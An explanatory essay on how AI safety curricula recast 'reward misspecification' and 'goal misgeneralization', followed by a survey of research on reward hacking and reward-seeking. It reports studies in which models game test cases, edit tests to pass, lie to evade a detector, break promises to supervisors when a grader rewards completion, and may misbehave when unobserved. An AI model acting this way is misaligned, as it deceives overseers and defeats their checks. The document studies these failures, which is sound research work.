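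In the 2022 version, Ngo kept almost the same explanation but renamed the problem "reward misspecification (also known as outer misalignment)". The second problem became "goal misgeneralization (also known as inner misalignment)". DeepMind's essay stayed on the required list. The paper by Hubinger's group moved to the optional readings, which now also included the paper by Pan's group. The fifth week changed from "Decomposing tasks for outer alignment" to "Decomposing tasks for better supervision".

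Ngo gives no reason in the text for the new names. One plausible reason is that inner alignment, as originally defined, applies only to systems that are optimizers, whereas people can recognize goal misgeneralization from a system's behavior. Ngo's own explanation relies only on the observation that reinforcement learning uses the reward function to adjust a policy, which doesn't use the function when it acts. One exercise asks students why the agents in DeepMind's essay do not show goal misgeneralization. A possible answer, in the case of the boat-racing agent, is that it was rewarded for hitting targets and kept hitting them.

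BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety, took over the course and in 2023 gave the topic a named unit, *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence*. The unit defines reward misspecification as the tendency of standard training techniques to accidentally give high rewards to undesirable behavior. Reward hacking is behavior that exploits this, and specification gaming is a broader term that also covers systems trained in other ways. The other half of the unit covers instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as power.

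This definition is broader than the one in the 2022 paper because it attributes the problem to the whole training method and includes loss functions, which most other machine learning uses in place of rewards. It also covers rewards learned from people. BlueDot opens the unit by observing that training language models on human feedback leads them to state fewer falsehoods but makes the remaining ones harder to spot. Amodei and his co-authors had discussed human evaluation mainly under scalable oversight. BlueDot teaches that RLHF partly remedies misspecification but can itself go wrong.

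BlueDot Impact's article *What is AI alignment?* uses the terms more loosely. It lists reward misspecification, reward hacking, specification gaming and "Goodharting" as other names for the outer alignment problem, and warns that people in the field disagree about what each term means. Its main example is a person who wants to make a company valuable and tells an AI to raise the company's share price. If the AI hacks the stock exchange, the goal was wrong, which is outer misalignment. If the AI has learned to seek news reports of a rising price, and hires journalists to write false ones, that is inner misalignment.

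Treating the terms as synonyms hides a disagreement about whether "the objective function" means the rule the designer had in mind or the code that computes the reward. *AI Safety 101*, an online textbook with a chapter on reward misspecification, also equates this problem with outer alignment. But it adds that reward hacking doesn't always require misspecification, because a correct reward function can have a buggy implementation. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" counted the same kind of bug among the causes of a wrong objective function.

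A reading group run by MAIA, a student organization at MIT, returned to the older heading, *Outer Alignment*, in 2026. The session covers reward misspecification and specification gaming, and DeepMind's 2020 essay is still the first required reading. The newer readings are about language models, including a 2024 paper on how RLHF can teach them to mislead the people who evaluate them. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the outline for the summer course, puts reward tampering under inner alignment. In 2016, tampering was considered a form of reward hacking, which put it in the wrong-objective category.

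### What the courses kept and dropped

| Problem in the 2016 paper | *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | Courses from 2022 on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Specification | The main topic under reward misspecification or outer alignment |
| Side effects | Specification | No unit and no required reading |
| Scalable oversight | Left out | One or two units |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | No unit |
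| Distributional shift | Robustness | Mostly as the setting for goal misgeneralization |

Nobody seems to have argued for dropping side effects. BlueDot's definition of reward misspecification covers them, since a robot that breaks a vase to save time gets a high reward for undesirable behavior. But most examples in the required readings are of agents that find a loophole. Students therefore learn more about how a reward function can contain a mistake than about how it can omit most of the world. This is an odd gap in courses about increasingly capable agents, since unauthorized changes to email and support tickets are now a measurable fault of office agents.

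Scalable oversight gained the most space. It was one of five problems in the 2016 paper, though it had its own category. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, it fills two of the nine numbered units after the introduction, one on breaking tasks into parts that people can check and one on adversarial techniques. The unit on misspecification refers students to these later units for the case where an evaluator can't tell truth from falsehood.

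The learning faults split into two categories. Cases in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal became goal misgeneralization, while BlueDot's article treats simple incompetence as a capabilities problem outside alignment. One of the article's examples of incompetence is a medical system that gives dangerous recommendations while trying to give accurate ones. The 2016 paper had used a medical classifier that makes confident errors as one illustration of distributional shift. BlueDot's article acknowledges that the line between the two categories is hard to draw for language models, because changing the prompt can reveal abilities that a model had seemed to lack.

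The courses also moved away from "accident", the central word of the 2016 paper. In the 2022 curriculum, Ngo notes that other writers use the term for the risks of misalignment, but generally avoids it because "deliberate" misbehavior by an AI is quite different from a standard accident. Under the 2016 definition, an AI that deceived its developers on purpose would still have caused an accident, as long as the developers hadn't intended it. Ngo therefore objects more to what the word suggests than to what the definition covers. "Accident" suggests a malfunction, and safeguards against malfunctions aren't designed for a machine that is working against them.

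### Evidence of the paper's influence

Judging by their reading lists, the courses did not take their material directly from the 2016 paper. It is missing from the required readings of November 2021, the full 2022 curriculum, BlueDot's 2023 unit and MAIA's 2026 session. Dan Hendrycks's separate machine-learning safety course listed it as optional reading in the first week. The required reading that week was *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks wrote with two of the 2016 authors. His course also included two papers on side effects as optional reading.

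The indirect links are easier to document. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg for detailed feedback, and all three later co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which credits the 2016 paper for the problem of side effects. Krakovna and Legg later worked on the specification gaming essay that nearly every version of the course assigns. Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the one that put "reward misspecification" in its title. Ngo's 2022 curriculum includes work by at least five of the 2016 paper's six authors, so students read a good deal by them without being directed to the paper itself.

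The source of the courses' phrase "reward misspecification" is less certain. A likely one is the paper by Pan and colleagues, which came out between the two versions of Ngo's text and is on the second version's reading list, but Ngo doesn't say so. Pan and colleagues cite the gridworlds and the paper on inner and outer alignment, but not "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" or DeepMind's essay. The phrase could also have come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" associates "misspecified objective functions" with that book, and a chapter of it was required reading in the same week of Ngo's course.

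## Can a failure always be traced to the objective?

The 2016 division is easy to apply to the vase-breaking robot, whose designer wrote the reward function by hand. It is harder to apply when the reward function is itself learned, or when an agent competently does something nobody rewarded.

### Substitutes for an expensive objective

OpenAI's 2017 announcement of its work on human feedback described a simulated robot that had to grasp an object while people judged it from video. The robot fooled them by placing its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

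This failure was both a problem of oversight and a problem with the objective. The evaluators knew what a grasp was but couldn't see well enough to recognize one. The objective was also wrong because the agent's reward came from their judgments, so a fake grasp could receive as much reward as a real one, and more judgments of the same kind would not have helped. Any easily evaluated substitute for an objective that is hard to evaluate is a wrong objective wherever the two disagree, as Amodei and colleagues partly conceded.

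A separate category for oversight is still useful because it suggests a different remedy. The white lines made it easier to judge whether a grasp had succeeded, so nobody had to redefine grasping.

Experiments can also distinguish a reward with a loophole from one that is too rarely informative. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a language model learned to explain decisions by citing the features behind them, and researchers could calculate the quality of each explanation exactly. Using that calculation as the reward for 150 training steps raised the average score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871. When the reward depended only on whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. A reward for the outcome alone gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150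 steps, and its score fell to 0.714.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which a proxy reward model, a substitute for the real objective, picks the best of several answers. As the number of answers grows, the true reward may rise at first and then fall. This pattern was more apparent when the proxy had learned from less data or from noisy labels. However, the researchers suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may make the true reward fall from the start.

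A poor result may also have any of several causes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) lists four for agents trained on human labels: the reward model may fit the labels badly, the agent may fail to maximize the learned reward, people may label clips incorrectly, or people may want something other than a high game score. Generating the labels from the game's own score removes the last two. In three of the games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), agents did much worse with a fully trained and frozen reward model than with one that kept learning alongside them.

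Developers can't always tell from training records that an objective is wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier marks each answer as right or wrong. Rewards can rise while a growing share of answers exploit the verifier's errors. According to the paper, if the verifier is the only source of feedback, even a complete record of every prompt, answer, label and adjustment to the model is equally consistent with different accounts of which answers are really correct. Someone has to check answers independently, so finding a wrong objective may require the expensive evaluations that the designers were trying to avoid.

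### Correct rewards and wrong goals

The maze with red doors was a thought experiment, but Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a similar failure in 2022 with the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares this agent to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease.

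"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attributes its third category of failures mainly to poor training data and imperfect beliefs. Poor data fits CoinRun, since every training level had the coin at the end. Imperfect beliefs fit less well, because knowing exactly where the coin was wouldn't have helped an agent whose goal was to reach the end of the level. Even if we describe the agent as having a false belief about what the reward was for, its policy need not contain any such belief for a designer to correct.

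The test of infinite data is also ambiguous here, because the result depends on which levels the data includes. Infinitely many levels with the coin at the end would still reward both goals equally, but if some levels had the coin elsewhere, the highest-scoring policy would be to collect it. On this second reading, the objective was correct and the fault lay in learning, as the term "goal misgeneralization" implies.

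A defender of the 2016 division can add that the third category suggests the right remedy, varying the training levels. But the paper's other safeguard, a system that detects its own poor performance, would not have helped, because the CoinRun agent was doing well by its own goal.

Alex Turner, lead author of the 2019 paper on attainable utility preservation, objects to dividing the problem into outer and inner alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI summarizes his essay in a 2023 notice, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems*. Turner criticizes the strategy of capturing what people want very precisely in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He argues that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

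If Turner is right, designers may not need a perfect objective, because an imperfect reward could still produce an agent with good goals. The reverse happened in CoinRun, where a correct reward produced an agent with the wrong goal. Turner's criticism weakens outer and inner alignment more as a plan for building safe AI than as a way to describe failures. An engineer can still ask whether CoinRun's designers rewarded the wrong thing without believing that a perfect reward function is possible.

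### Reward hacking after training on honest answers

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a model that learned to hack from data without a single hack in it. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that case specially. The experiment had four steps:

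1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. They kept only honest solutions, choosing from ten attempts at each problem. An AI judge filtered out hacks, and a manual check caught two or three that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They removed the instruction that encouraged hacking and trained the model on these solutions, including the reasoning it had written before each one.
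4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, hacking became less common. The written reasoning in the training examples is the likely explanation. It mentioned the test cases in half of the examples and included an intention to pass them in 32%, although the final programs were honest. Without the instruction, the model was learning to think about passing tests unprompted.

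The effect depends on the model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already hacked often, and they hacked less after training on the same examples, though still more than after standard training. The researchers write that this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models hack today. They also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, instead of reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post added that filtering out every hack creates its own difference between training and testing.

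A defender of the wrong-objective category can reply that the labels were perfect only for the final programs. The training objective was also to reproduce the reasoning, some of which was about passing a faulty test, so by that standard the objective was wrong. But if an objective has to be right about the reasoning behind every answer, very few will count as correct. CoinRun's reward could equally be called wrong, because it didn't distinguish an agent pursuing the coin from one trying to reach the end of the level.

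Prompts can also change what a model learns from a faulty training signal. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added requests for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts. For example, they asked for code that works only on the test cases provided, then trained the model on examples of such code. In four settings, this made models less likely to learn the behavior, without much loss of the desired abilities. A plausible reason is that a model that hacks on request is following an instruction, so training puts less pressure on it to learn a general habit of hacking.

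*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to answers that the model generated itself. The researchers used tasks with scores that were easy to game, such as keyword counts. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each task, and they trained it on those that scored highest. When the prompt was the same for writing and training, the model became more likely to game the score, even if the prompt discouraged gaming. When they kept the same scoring rule but added an invitation to "overfit your response to the evaluation criteria" only for the training step, gaming fell below its original rate.

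In another of their experiments, the reward depended partly on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. Undetected lies ranked above the truth and detected lies below it, so the best policy was to lie without getting caught. Models trained with changed prompts lied less than those trained normally. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, however, normal training reduced the rate of deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while changing the prompts reduced it only to 6.0%. Correcting the reward therefore worked better when the researchers could do it.

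Changing prompts has other limits. Azarbal and colleagues found that their method made models somewhat worse at following instructions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide bad behavior, which may return when a prompt contains the right trigger.

Models also differ in how readily they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models were much more likely to extend hacking to new problems. Anthropic found that training on a large set of documents could change how often a model hacked. As in Vaid's experiments, the available loopholes alone did not determine how much a model hacked.

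*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) defends the older view that the problem lies in the reward. It considers developers who add a reward model and a monitor that reads the AI's written reasoning to a verifier, forming a new reward function that may still misjudge unfamiliar behavior or miss disguised reasoning. The model maximizes the reward it gets, but "the reward we give it is not the reward we want". This mismatch explains why a loophole exists, though not why some models exploit it far more than others.

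### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner, who mentored the GPT-4o-mini experiment, had suggested that perfect labels might still lead to bad behavior. The suggestion came from the argument in Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent doesn't necessarily want reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If designers reward a robot for putting away trash, the robot becomes more inclined to notice trash and pick it up, but it need not want to press the button that delivers the reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which favored genes that spread, although people don't try to have as many children as possible.

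Turner's account changes the 2016 paper's picture of a capable agent that finds bugs in its reward function, because an agent need not search for them. The boat-racing agent could have come across the lagoon by chance and kept circling because circling brought points. A loophole that no agent encountered during training would not have strengthened any behavior. Training may also never produce the reward-maximizing policy that the 2016 test is about.

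The experiment with honest answers gives this view some support. But a commenter on the post pointed out that while training on written reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely, it is less clear that training strengthens the hidden computation that produced the answer, since a different computation could produce the same words.

Højmark and colleagues tested how far language models base their behavior on what they believe a grader rewards, a tendency the researchers call reward-seeking. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act identically. The researchers therefore set the two against each other:

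1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an invented conflict. In one version, the grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other version reverses the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each version. They didn't simply state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.
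3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

Let rate₁ be how often the first style appears when the grader rewards it and the leadership prefers the opposite, and rate₂ how often it appears when the preferences are reversed. Then

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂,

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the model might have inferred that users shared it and changed its code to please them.

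The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The models' choices showed little comparable change when users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law conflicted, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

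They found a larger effect when honesty was at stake. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The late version's rate before reading any documents was close to 87%, so most of its gap came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

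Training that rewarded hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. On one style of code, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The rise was less clear on two of the four main evaluations. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

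Turner's argument that reward doesn't automatically become an agent's goal is compatible with these results. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can earn high rewards without reasoning about reward. But language models are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about them. In one test, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after finding a stray line indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers.

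The 2016 paper's description of an agent that looks for flaws in its reward fits models like this better than Turner's account of the boat-racing agent would suggest. A model that tries to satisfy its grader may exploit a flaw it never met in training. Yet correcting the grader may not solve the problem. A reward-seeking model could behave perfectly under a perfect grader, whose objective would pass the three-way test, and still misbehave when it believes that nobody is grading it.

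### Whose intention makes an objective wrong?

An objective is wrong only relative to what someone wants, and the 2016 paper uses what the designer wants as the standard. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) applied three of the paper's problems to real cases and found this standard too narrow.

Their examples of unsafe exploration are fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars, which they regard as public tests of unfinished products. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the system didn't distinguish the white side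 of a truck from the sky. Investigators found that the driver, who could have intervened, relied too heavily on the system and didn't understand its limits.

The example of scalable oversight is a cancer tool that IBM built with its Watson system for a hospital in Houston, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines when regulators approved a new drug after results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The program closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

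To illustrate side effects, Raji and Dobbe use a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that exposed private viewing records. They argue that a company may knowingly pursue goals that harm people with less power. They also include harms from the process of building AI, such as poor pay for the workers who label data. In their view, safety requirements should come from everyone a system affects, not only from its developers.

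Amodei and colleagues supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but limited their paper to accidents, which they treated as a separate class of problem. They also described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, so their concern extended beyond the designer's wishes. A technical category doesn't have to cover every cause of harm. Uber needed both better software and managers who checked on its operators, and the 2016 paper's categories apply mainly to the software.

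This reply works less well for Netflix. If the company got the better recommendations it wanted and accepted the risk to privacy, its objective matched its intentions, and the result wouldn't be an accident under the 2016 definition. But the same objective was wrong if judged by what subscribers wanted. The result of the three-way test depends on whose wishes V represents, and the test provides no way to choose between them.
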